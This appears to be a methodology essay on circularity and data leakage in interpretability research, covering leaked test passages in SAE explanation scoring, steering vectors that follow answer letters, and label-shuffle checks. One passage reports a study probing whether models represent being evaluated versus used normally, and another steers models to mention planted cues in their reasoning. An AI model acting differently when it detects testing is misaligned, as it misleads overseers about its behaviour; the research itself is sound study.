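In October 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reported a fault in delphi. The program draws passages for the explainer and the scorer in separate steps, but it resets the random seed to the same value before each one. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers, so the second draw partly repeats the first. For every feature tested, the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 activating test passages.

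A simple procedure, inferred from the reported count of 10, would produce exactly that number. Suppose the program sorts the activating passages into ten equal groups by strength, then draws 4 from each group for the explainer (40 in total) and 5 from each group for the scorer (50 in total). In the first group, both draws use the same random numbers, so the scorer gets all 4 of the explainer's passages. The scorer's draw has then used one more random number than the explainer's, so only 3 passages overlap in the second group, then 2 in the third, 1 in the fourth, and none after that. The total is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10.

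To see how much the overlap matters, suppose the scorer recognises 95% of the passages the explainer saw and 75% of the others. The measured recall is

(10 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.75)/50 = 0.79,

when it should be 0.75. Balanced accuracy gives recall half the weight, so it rises by 0.02. The two percentages are made up for illustration. In general, the inflation is half the share of repeated passages times the gap between the two recognition rates.

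An error of 0.02 won't make a useless explanation look good. It also mostly cancels when a researcher uses the same version of the program and the same settings to compare two SAEs, since the same share of passages repeats for both. The error can distort some other comparisons more.

The overlap could reverse a close comparison between two explainers, because it helps an explainer that copies details from its examples more than one that generalises. Suppose the scorer recognises 98% of seen passages and 70% of unseen ones with explainer A's explanations, and 76% and 74% with explainer B's. B's recall on new text is 4 points higher. But if a fifth of the test passages are repeated, A's measured recall is 75.6% and B's is 74.4%, so A appears better.

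A chart of recall by activation strength could also show a false trend. In the reconstruction, all the repeated passages fall in the first four groups. The explainer has seen 4 of the 5 test passages in the first group, which raises that group's recall from 0.75 to 0.91, while the last six groups stay at 0.75. Paulo and colleagues publish charts of this kind that show accuracy falling as activations get weaker. Some decline is likely anyway, since weak activations often fit the explanation less well, but a program with this fault could exaggerate it.

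The worst case is a study of how many passages to show the explainer. Under the same reconstruction, the overlap grows slowly at first and then becomes total when the two draws are the same size:

| Passages shown to the explainer | Repeated among 50 test passages | Rise in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.10 |

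A researcher would conclude that 50 examples are much better than 40, when the only change is that the test has become completely circular. Paulo and colleagues found that showing more examples raised scores slightly. They tested on 100 activating passages, so the table doesn't apply to them directly, and there is no evidence that their version of the program had the fault.

The report covers commit 4fea06e of the code, and later versions may differ. Users of any version can check for overlap by listing the passages in the two sets for a few features and counting the matches.

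Using different seeds to draw the explainer's and scorer's passages does not fix the problem, because independent draws from the same pool can still overlap by chance. If a feature has 200 activating passages and the explainer saw 40 of them, on average 20% of the scorer's passages will be repeats, the same share as with the fault. If the feature has 10,000 passages, the share is only 0.4%. The program should remove the explainer's passages from the pool before it draws the scorer's.

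### One call that writes the explanation and the score

Some researchers don't separate writing from scoring. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proposed a new kind of SAE and compared its features with those of older designs. They sampled 100 features per method and gave GPT-4o the contexts in which each feature was most active. In a single reply, GPT-4o classified the feature, described it in one sentence and rated it from 1 to 5. A 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions among the contexts, a 4 allows one or two exceptions, and a 1 means no visible pattern. In their main setting, the new SAE averaged 4.44 and the best older design 4.25.

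In the regret example, GPT-4o would read 20 e-mails from companies to unhappy customers, describe the feature as "apologies from businesses to their customers" and rate that description 5. The rating is correct under the rubric because all 20 e-mails fit the description. The politician's statement and the brother's letter cannot lower the rating because GPT-4o does not see them. A description that is too broad would not lower it either, because GPT-4o sees no text on which the feature is inactive.

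Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human annotators, and the two matched exactly for 91 of 100 features. The annotators used the same prompts and rubric, so the agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do. It doesn't show whether the descriptions hold for other text, which the annotators were not asked to test.

The ratings still measure how alike a feature's strongest contexts look to a reader, and an SAE whose features have more uniform contexts may well be easier to work with. Comparing SAEs on this measure is reasonable as long as GPT-4o reads about the same number of contexts for each feature. The number matters because a shorter list is more likely to contain no exceptions. If a tenth of a feature's contexts break the pattern, four contexts will all fit it 66% of the time, while 40 contexts will all fit it only about 1.5% of the time. Zeng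 and colleagues accept features with as few as four active contexts, so some features could get a 5 more easily than others.

A rating of 4.44 out of 5 is not an accuracy of 89%, and it should not be placed in a table next to detection scores. A researcher who already has one-call descriptions can test them properly by drawing new activating passages, adding inactive ones and asking a model to tell the two apart using only the description. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimate for detection, this would cost about 60 cents for 100 features.

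### Revising an explanation, or keeping the best of several

Suppose the researcher has kept the explainer's examples separate from the test passages, and the scorer accepts only 38 of the 50 that activate the feature. Showing the 12 misses to the explainer and asking for a better sentence is a sensible way to improve the explanation, and OpenAI experimented with revised explanations in 2023. But the explainer has then seen those 12 passages, so the test set can no longer give an independent score.

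In the regret example, the explainer is given the politician's statement and the brother's letter and rewrites the explanation as "apologies by companies, politicians and relatives". If the scorer now recognises 95% of the 12 passages it missed before and still accepts the other 38, measured recall rises from 0.76 to 0.99. The new explanation may be better, but recall would rise just as much if the explainer had only listed who was apologising in those 12 passages, and the scorer would still miss an apology from a football coach.

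Revising an explanation can also make the other half of the balanced accuracy, the share of inactive passages rejected, circular. If the explainer is given the inactive passages that the scorer wrongly accepted, it can add exceptions for them, such as "but not in song lyrics". An ordinary overlap between the two sets does not make this share circular.

Choosing among several explanations uses up the test passages more slowly. The explainer never sees them, but the researcher keeps the sentence that happened to suit them. Take five explanations that are equally good, each with a true recall of 0.75 and a true rejection rate of 0.90. On 50 activating and 50 inactive passages, the balanced accuracy of each has a standard error of

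½ × √(0.75 × 0.25/50 + 0.90 × 0.10/50) = 0.037.

If the five explanations' errors were independent, the best one would score about 0.04 too high on average. If they share half of their error variance because all five are scored on the same passages, the inflation is about 0.03, which is still more than the delphi overlap produced in the earlier example. The inflation is larger with small test sets. Choosing among five such explanations with 14 sequences, as in SAEBench, could overstate the winner's accuracy by up to about 0.11.

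Small sets also make the choice of explanation unreliable. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* scored 105 explanations of 49 features, mostly two per feature, on two collections of passages. When it split each feature's passages in half, the best-scoring explanation differed between the halves about 25% of the time in one collection and 31% in the other. Random choices between two explanations would differ half the time, so the scores did carry information. But with ten passages per feature in the second collection, a researcher would often keep the wrong explanation and report an inflated score for it.

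Selecting an explanation on one kind of score and reporting another is still circular if both scores use the same passages. Paulo and colleagues suggest quickly trying out explanations with an embedding score, which takes little compute and uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the explanation. They found that their different scores for the same explanations are positively correlated, so an explanation chosen for its high embedding score on a set of passages will tend to score well on detection with those passages too.

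### A third set of passages

As with steering vectors, the remedy is to split the data before starting. The researcher divides the activating passages into three sets and the inactive passages used for scoring into two. The explainer writes from the first activating set. The researcher uses the second to score, revise and choose among drafts as often as necessary, then scores the final explanation once on the third.

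For a feature with 200 activating passages, a reasonable split is 40 to write the explanation, 60 to choose or revise it, and 100 to test it. If the test also includes 100 inactive passages and the true rates are the same as above, the balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 0.026, so even this fairly large test leaves a single feature's score uncertain by about 0.05 either way.

Many features don't have 200 example passages. For a rare feature, the simplest solution is to avoid choosing among several explanations. The researcher fixes the explainer's instructions in advance and keeps the first sentence it writes, so two sets of passages are enough, one for writing the explanation and one for scoring it. The explanation may be slightly worse than the best of five, but selection won't inflate its score.

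A researcher can compare ten versions of the explainer's prompt on one random group of features, then run the best version on a second group and report only the second group's scores. The first group needs no third set of examples, because its scores serve only to choose the prompt. The same division works for an explainer that has been trained on scores, another use that Paulo and colleagues propose. Training might teach the explainer facts about particular features, so testing it on new passages for those features would not be enough.

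Reusing the first group of features would do little harm if the group were large. Paulo and colleagues tested their design choices on just over 500 features. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 500 features has a standard error of 0.0045, and the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts would be overrated by less than 0.01. With 20 features, it would be overrated by about 0.03.

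The size of the third set also depends on the claim. Ten activating and 10 inactive passages per feature are enough to estimate the average quality of an SAE's explanations if the researcher scores hundreds of features. The standard error of each feature's score is then about 0.08, but over 500 features this noise contributes only about 0.004 to the error of the average. To support a claim about one feature, for example that it responds to deception and could be used to detect it, the researcher needs hundreds of test passages for that feature alone.

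The researcher should keep the explanation unchanged after the test, because an explainer given more passages may write a quite different one, and the old score would not apply to it. Recomputing a steering vector from more prompts, by contrast, changes it only a little.

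## When held-out data still share too much with the derivation data

Testing a vector on new prompts removes the self-term, but not anything the new prompts share with the old ones by design. Suppose the researcher makes all 200 politeness pairs from one template, in which the polite prompt always begins "Respond diplomatically" and the blunt one "Reply bluntly". The vector will then contain the difference between "Respond" and "Reply", which has nothing to do with politeness. Every held-out pair has the same difference, so it will raise the held-out score too.

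To see the size of the problem, write each pair's difference as dᵢ = μ + t + eᵢ, where μ comes from the concept, t from the template and eᵢ from accidents of the pair. If the three are unrelated and S is the covariance of the accidents, the expected reading scores are:

- |μ|² + |t|² + tr S/n on the n derivation pairs,
- |μ|² + |t|² on new pairs from the same template,
- |μ|² on pairs from an unrelated template.

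Writing more pairs reduces tr S/n but does not change |t|². Splitting by template would solve the problem, but it requires at least two templates.

### Vectors that follow the answer letter

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions, where the answer letters are part of the template. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a vector's effect comes from the letters. Its main data set, NormBank, labels behaviour in social situations as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. In the derivation prompts, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector from taboo to expected also pointed from A to C.

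They derived vectors for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They derived each vector from up to 2,048 pairs and tested it on up to 512 others. By the standards of the earlier sections, the test is clean, because no combination of setting and behaviour appeared in both sets and they fixed the layer and strength in advance.

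They then kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters meant in the test questions. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that controls meaning should favour A, while one that controls letters should still favour C. The table shows how far steering shifted log-probability from the source answer to the target answer. The values are averaged over models and contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

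| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected, as in derivation | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

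An ordinary held-out test would have produced only the 4.63 in the top row. Over all six rows, each meaning gets each letter equally often, so a fixed preference for certain letters cancels out of the last column's average (1.0), and a fixed preference for certain meanings cancels out of the middle column's average (3.6). The two averages add up to almost exactly the original effect, so nearly four fifths of it came from the letters.

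Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, making 108 versions of each question. In all four models, the effect followed the letter more than its row. The effect shrank when the letters changed, and in Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A, B, C to 0.32 with numbers. Averaged over these versions, meaning still had a larger effect than letters in one model, Qwen (2.20 versus 1.55).

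The letters probably got into the vectors because the researchers recorded activations just before the answer, when the model had already read the options. When they recorded at the end of the scenario, before the options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. The effect on meaning, already small at 0.017, also fell, to 0.007, so recording earlier removed the artefact but did not produce a vector that worked.

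Results on other data sets were mixed. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, letters again mattered more than meaning on average, though not in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which rates actions as bad, ok or good, meaning mattered more under all five reassignments. Steering shifted probability toward the intended meaning by 0.07 to 0.20 and toward the original letter by −0.02 to 0.10.

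That reversal may be due to the choice of layer rather than the data set. For Social Chemistry 101, Gao and colleagues steered at earlier layers in three of the four models. On NormBank, too, meaning was slightly ahead of letters when they steered halfway through the models, and letters were ahead only in later layers. A researcher who picks a late layer because it gives the largest effect on multiple-choice questions may therefore be picking the layer where steering best controls letters.

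### Balanced letters and changed prompts

An obvious remedy is to assign the letters at random in the derivation pairs, so that the difference between A and B averages out. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this for 40 data sets, most with 1,000 questions, and kept half of each for testing. They measured steerability, the slope of the effect across seven steering strengths. Braun later used this measure to rank behaviours.

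The vectors were still unreliable. On several data sets, steering moved almost half of the test questions in the wrong direction, which an average over all the questions would hide. The effect also depended on the letters. Steering worked better when B was the desired answer in a data set on corrigibility, and when A was in one on self-awareness. Randomly assigning the letters stops the vector from simply encoding "A", but the model can still be easier to steer toward one letter than the other. A researcher can check for both problems without running more tests by reporting the effect separately for each letter, along with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

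Tan and colleagues also derived vectors with ordinary prompts and tested them with system or user prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Data sets that were easy to steer with the ordinary prompts were mostly easy to steer with the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama 2 7B and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B. On average, though, the effects were smaller, especially in Qwen. Transfer also tended, weakly, to be worse when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is a problem because people mostly steer toward behaviour that a model doesn't show by itself.

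All of these tests kept the multiple-choice format. Gao and colleagues dropped it for three vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2. They had the steered models answer open questions, and three language models rated the answers from 0 to 10. The results matched the multiple-choice test for only one behaviour:

| Behaviour | Multiple-choice test | Change in open answers |
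|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increase | +1.60 |
| Refusal | Large increase | −0.13, not distinguishable from zero |
| Sycophancy | No increase | +1.11 |

Changing the format can therefore reveal an effect as well as remove one. Someone who tested the sycophancy vector only on multiple-choice questions would have discarded a vector that works.

### Other languages and other data sets

A change of language alters nearly every word of a prompt while leaving the request the same. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* derives vectors from English text and tests them on requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It defines cross-lingual retention as

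R = (average improvement in the other four languages) / (improvement in English).

The improvement is the gain in a combined rating over the unsteered model. The combined rating is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. On Gemma 2 2B, retention was 1.00 for prompting the model to express the concept and 0.46 for the difference in means.

Steering raised the concept rating by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, so the 0.46 doesn't show that the vector loses half its effect outside English. Steering lowered the relevance rating by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and the fluency rating by 0.26 and 0.58. Outside English, the vector still expressed the concept but reduced the quality of the replies more, and the combined rating can't separate these two effects. A steering strength that suits English may be too high for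 other languages.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to steering. The study chose each steering method's strength on the same English prompts it used for the English score. This inflates the denominator of R for steering but not for prompting, which has no strength to choose. The bias is probably small, because the study chose one strength per method based on its average over many concepts.

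Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found much better transfer. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a planted cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and steered the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. This worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B. With the professor cue, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned it by 26 percentage points on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

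They tested vectors derived with one cue on questions with another cue, and vectors derived from one data set on the other data sets. A transferred vector did about as well as one derived in the test setting. Across all three models, its effect correlated strongly with the effect of the vector derived in the test setting (0.87 for cues and 0.97 for data sets), but hardly at all with how well it had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

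The high correlations are inflated because both effects were measured on the same test questions and against the same unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on different halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for data sets, partly because half-sized samples are noisier. After they corrected for this noise, both correlations were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for cues is imprecise.

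For each vector, the researchers chose the layer where a classifier best recognised whether the model had mentioned the cue, using test questions from the vector's original setting. This could have favoured the vectors in their original settings and made transfer look worse than it is. Transfer between cues could also look better than it is, because the researchers split the questions separately for each cue. A GPQA question used for derivation with one cue may therefore have appeared in the test with another. The comparison between data sets doesn't have this problem.

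Researchers can use the same comparison to see how much a shared template contributes to any steering result. They would test two vectors on the same questions, one derived from the same source as the questions and one from a different source. If the same-source vector does much better, part of its effect probably depends on something specific to that source. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the same-source vector had no clear advantage.

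### Explanations of the strongest activations

Passages can share too much in the same way. In the regret example, the explainer got only company e-mails by bad luck. If the feature is most active on such e-mails, the explainer would get only company e-mails every time a researcher used the passages that activate the feature most. Splitting the top 40 passages into 20 for the explainer and 20 for the scorer would put company e-mails in both sets, and the explanation "apologies from businesses to their customers" would get a perfect score on passages the explainer had never seen. If the feature is active on 10,000 passages, these 40 make up 0.4% of them.

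Paulo and colleagues compared three ways to pick the 40 passages shown to the explainer: those with the strongest activations, a random sample, and equal numbers from each part of the activation range. They scored all the explanations on passages from the whole range.

| Explainer's passages | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
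| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Explanations written from the strongest passages are narrower, so they work better for ruling out passages where the feature is inactive but worse for identifying weak activations. These effects offset each other, which is partly why using the strongest passages typically causes only a small loss.

Individual features can differ much more. Given only the strongest passages, the explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The feature was also active on "buff" and on the television character Buffy, which the explainer picked up only when given passages from the whole range. The narrow explanation had a detection score of 0.74, and the broad one 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages produced the better explanation. They were clearly about food, often leftovers, and that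 explanation scored 0.89. Given a random sample, the explainer produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

Either sample can therefore work better for writing an explanation, but the scorer's passages should cover the whole range in both cases. If a researcher had scored the buffer explanations only on the strongest passages, they would have had no reason to prefer the broad explanation.

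Even examples that cover a neuron's whole activation range come from a particular body of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

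Each of the three patterns was clear, and a held-out test on more top sentences from the same source would probably have confirmed it. Across four data sets, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron for 25 randomly chosen neurons. They found patterns in 80% of sets of ten top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in activation space, and only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. A coherent set of top passages is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything.

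SAE features are active on far fewer texts than BERT neurons, which may make them less prone to this problem. Paulo and colleagues' scores depended little on the data set, but an average can hide individual features that behave like neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several data sets, which takes little extra work once the scoring program exists.

### Scoring items that give away the answer

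The program that builds the test can also put the same clue in every item. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. A simple rule that ignores both the explanation and the text reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the items in these runs, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored them.

The rule is to answer yes whenever the middle token is marked. Neuronpedia cuts each activating example to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth (middle) token in 91.3% of cases. The program marks the active tokens in these examples. In non-activating examples, it marks positions drawn with a fixed random seed, and those positions almost never include the ninth.

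The exact figure depends on how the study reconstructed the marks, because the stored runs don't record which tokens had them. The study rebuilt the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only about half of the runs. But a rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969, regardless of their positions. Activating examples had 1.9 marks on average, and non-activating ones had 3.6.

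This fault is separate from the overlap in delphi, where the explainer had already seen some of the test passages. Here, even a perfect split wouldn't help, because the same program builds the items on both sides. To show this, the study trained a small model to predict activations from the text and the explanation, using Neuronpedia's examples for 360 features. On 100 other features, its predictions correlated at 0.526 with the true activations. The same kind of model trained without explanations reached 0.438. On ordinary text, cut at random points so that the peak could be anywhere, the first model's correlation fell to 0.193.

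The language models showed no sign of using the middle-token clue. For each of three scorers, the clue gave the wrong answer on 16 items. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating examples without a middle mark and rejected all 5 non-activating examples with one. These are very few items, and the scorers may still have used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, although other properties of the features could explain this.

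Researchers who compare features care more about the order of the scores than their level. To test the order, the study scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Jev predicted activations both on Neuronpedia's cropped examples and on ordinary text cut at random points. If the clue determined the ranking, scores on the cropped examples should agree more with a rule that simply predicts activity on the middle token than with the scores on ordinary text. Instead, their rank correlation was 0.512 with the rule and 0.732 with the scores on ordinary text. Under criteria fixed before the analysis, the study concluded that harm to the ranking had not been shown.

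That does not show that the ranking is safe. The test covered one scorer and 49 features from one SAE, and nobody has checked whether it would detect a partial reordering. The average score fell from 0.478 on the cropped examples to 0.331 on ordinary text, although the two sets also differed in length and in their share of non-activating text. Comparing features scored by the same program seems reasonable for now, but a score of 0.84 from a program like this is weak evidence of how good an explanation is.

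Cutting passages at random points removes the position clue. The program could remove the clues in the marks by copying the pattern of marks from a random activating example onto each non-activating one. The study works out this second fix but doesn't test it.

### New texts that fit the pattern

Detection and fuzzing can also overlook text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature. The activating passages in the test are chosen because the feature was active on them. If the regret feature is inactive on half of all apologies, those apologies can enter the test only as non-activating passages, and a random sample of ordinary text will contain very few of them. The explanation "expressions of regret" could then score well even though the feature is inactive on half of all apologies.

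Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this with newly generated texts. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask for 10 similar ones, then run the new texts through the original model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They deliberately leave the feature's explanation out of the prompt. In early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

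They applied the test to 2,061 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on an ordinary automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. With only 10 texts per feature, some of the 82 are probably bad luck, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less only about one time in 600, so luck can't explain most of the 23.

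Low sensitivity could also mean that the new texts were poor imitations. Tian and colleagues tested this by having people compare texts with passages that activate a feature, without knowing where the texts came from. The raters judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the passages, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a more specialised feature takes over some of another feature's cases. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, which fits this explanation because they have more specialised features that could do this.

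The test also has limits. Ten of the 15 passages are the feature's strongest, so the new texts mostly imitate those, and a feature like the one for "buffer" could pass while its weaker activations remained unexplained. The study also covered only features with enough examples that still responded when the passages were shortened. This excluded 79% of the features in SAEs of this width, including all the rare ones. The sensitivity test and a detection test over the whole range each catch most of what the other misses.

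### A ladder of independence

The tests in this section can be ordered by how much their data share with the data used to derive the vector or explanation, from most to least.

| Test data | Steering vector | Feature explanation | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same items | Derivation prompts | Passages the explainer saw | A description of those items |
| New items made the same way | Other questions from the same template | Other top passages from the same text | It works on more items of this kind |
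| New items with arbitrary details changed | Reassigned answer letters | Random cuts and matching marks | It doesn't depend on those details |
| New format or range | Open answers, other system prompts | Passages with weak as well as strong activations | It works in the formats or range tested |
| New sources | Another data set, author or language | Another body of text, or newly written texts | It works beyond the material it came from |

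How much the test data must differ from the derivation data depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer a model only on multiple-choice questions with fixed letters can stop at the second rung, and even a vector that tracks the letters may be good enough. Claiming to have found a politeness direction requires the top rung, preferably with several new sources, because success on one doesn't show that the vector works on others.

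A new source can still share things with the old one at lower rungs of the ladder. For example, a second data set may give A, B and C the same meanings as the first, so a vector that follows the letters would also pass a test on it. Before relying on a new source, the researcher should list what it shares with the old one, including the letters, the opening words, the language model that wrote the prompts and the one that rates the replies.

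Data from a new source must also not be used for tuning. If the researcher lowers the steering strength until the results in Spanish improve, a claim about other languages needs a test in a language other than Spanish.

When test prompts are few, it is usually better to use them all on the highest rung the claim requires than to spread them over several rungs. In the earlier plan, 80 test prompts gave a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points for the change in polite replies. Splitting them into 40 from the old template and 40 from a new source would give a standard error of about 11 points for each result and about 15 for the difference between them, so even a drop of 25 points from one to the other could be chance. If the vector works on the highest rung, the lower rungs matter little, and if it fails, the researcher can test lower rungs with new prompts to find out what it depended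 on.

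## Checking a finished result for circularity

Someone checking a finished result, their own or a published one, first needs to know which data were used to make each choice. If the same data were used to make a choice and to compute the reported score, rerunning part of the analysis can usually show whether the overlap matters. Many of these reruns take little compute because they reuse stored activations.

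### Tracing each choice to its data

For a steering vector, the checker lists the chosen direction, layer, strength, token position and any SAE features, along with any prompts or results the researchers left out. For a feature explanation, the checker lists the features studied, the explainer's instructions and the explanation's wording. Next to each choice, the checker notes which prompts or passages informed it and how many options the researchers tried.

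Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, asked whether six models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model is talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. They then used this direction to distinguish real user conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model. They also steered four of the models and rated how openly the replies mentioned being tested.

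| Choice | Data that informed it | Also used for the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Direction at each layer | 16 pairs of prompts | No |
| Layer with the best AUROC | Test prompts | Yes |
| Layer and strength with the largest steering effect | 1,000 MASK prompts | Yes |
| Steered runs left out | Whether the replies were empty | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column shows where to look, but not how large the problem is. With 1,000 prompts per setting, picking the largest steering effect can add only a few hundredths of a point to shifts of 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The choice of layer for the AUROC is harder to dismiss. User conversations and MASK questions differ in length and style, so an unrelated direction may separate them at some layer by chance. The AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, which suggests that this happens here. Heidari and colleagues compared their result with a random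 direction. A better comparison would be a direction computed from the same 16 pairs with the labels swapped at random, evaluated at its best layer.

Exclusions are easy to overlook. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* kept only the vectors that significantly changed their intended behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 of 67 in its three models. This makes sense for a study of side effects, but averaging the intended effects of the remaining vectors from the same data would make steering look more effective than it is.

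When a paper doesn't explain how its layer was chosen, the checker can ask the researchers, as Vul and colleagues did in brain imaging. If the researchers don't answer, it is safest to assume that the test prompts influenced the choice.

### Five reruns, from cheapest to most expensive

| Rerun | What it takes | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave each item out | Stored activations | Self-terms | Choices made with all the items |
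| Compare derivation and held-out scores | Some new prompts | Any fit to accidents of the derivation prompts | Anything both sets share |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat everything | Stored activations, or many new replies for steering | Procedures that score well on noise | Confounds |
| Shuffle explanations between features | A second round of scoring | Scores that don't depend on the explanation | Passages the explainer has already seen |
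| Use a randomised network | New activations, and new SAEs for explanations | Patterns that exist without training | Whether a pattern is the right explanation |

The leave-one-out formula given earlier covers the average score of a difference in means. An AUROC needs a different procedure because it compares texts from different pairs, and both texts in a comparison should be scored with the same direction. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a small medical study, leaves out two patients at a time, one from each group, and compares their scores under a fit to the remaining patients. For the politeness vector, the researcher would leave out pairs i and j, compute the direction from the rest, and check whether the polite text of pair i scores above the blunt text of pair j. The medical study also warns that its patients had already informed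 the choice of measurements, and that leaving them out afterwards cannot undo this. The same problem arises if the researcher chose the layer using all 50 pairs.

A gap between the derivation score and the held-out score reflects ordinary overfitting. If there is no gap, either the concept is strong or the two sets are too similar. *bioLeak* (2026), a toolkit for finding leaks in biomedical data, found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples with one in the training data and the other in the test data, even in an analysis that kept each study on one side of the split. To check for this in prompts, the researcher can rank all derivation–test pairs by similarity and read the closest ones.

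### Shuffling the labels

In this null run, the researcher swaps the labels within each pair by coin flip, repeats the whole procedure and records the score. After B such runs,

p = (1 + the number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

With 200 runs, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

For reading a difference in means, the runs cost almost nothing. Swapping the labels of pair i only changes the sign of dᵢ. With εᵢ = ±1 for the coin flips, the score of pair i becomes

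εᵢ(ε₁ d₁·dᵢ + ε₂ d₂·dᵢ + … + εₙ dₙ·dᵢ)/n,

so one table of dot products is enough for any number of shuffles. Dropping the term with dᵢ·dᵢ and dividing by n − 1 gives the leave-one-out version. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for linear classifiers and estimates that 1,000 shuffles at 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. It also explains why resampling the test items is no substitute: that keeps the fitted classifier fixed and so misses the variation that comes from fitting it.

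If several pairs share a topic, their labels should flip together. Otherwise the null run treats them as independent and makes chance results look rarer than they are.

The shuffled runs must repeat every selection step. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated studies of 40 people with no real difference between the two groups, and picked the best of eight ways to classify them. When the labels were shuffled only after that choice, 24% of the studies were significant at the 5% level, compared with 4% when every shuffle repeated the choice. Each figure comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies, so the exact rates are uncertain.

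The same effect appears across layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained classifiers to detect wrong medical answers from a model's activations. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached up to 0.622. The real scores, 0.71 to 0.77, are higher than that, but a best-layer score of 0.62 would be no better than shuffled labels can produce, even though it is well above 0.5. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) correctly accounts for this by swapping true and false within pairs 200 times, searching all 29 layers each time, and comparing the real maximum with the 200 shuffled ones. None of the shuffled maximums reached the real one.

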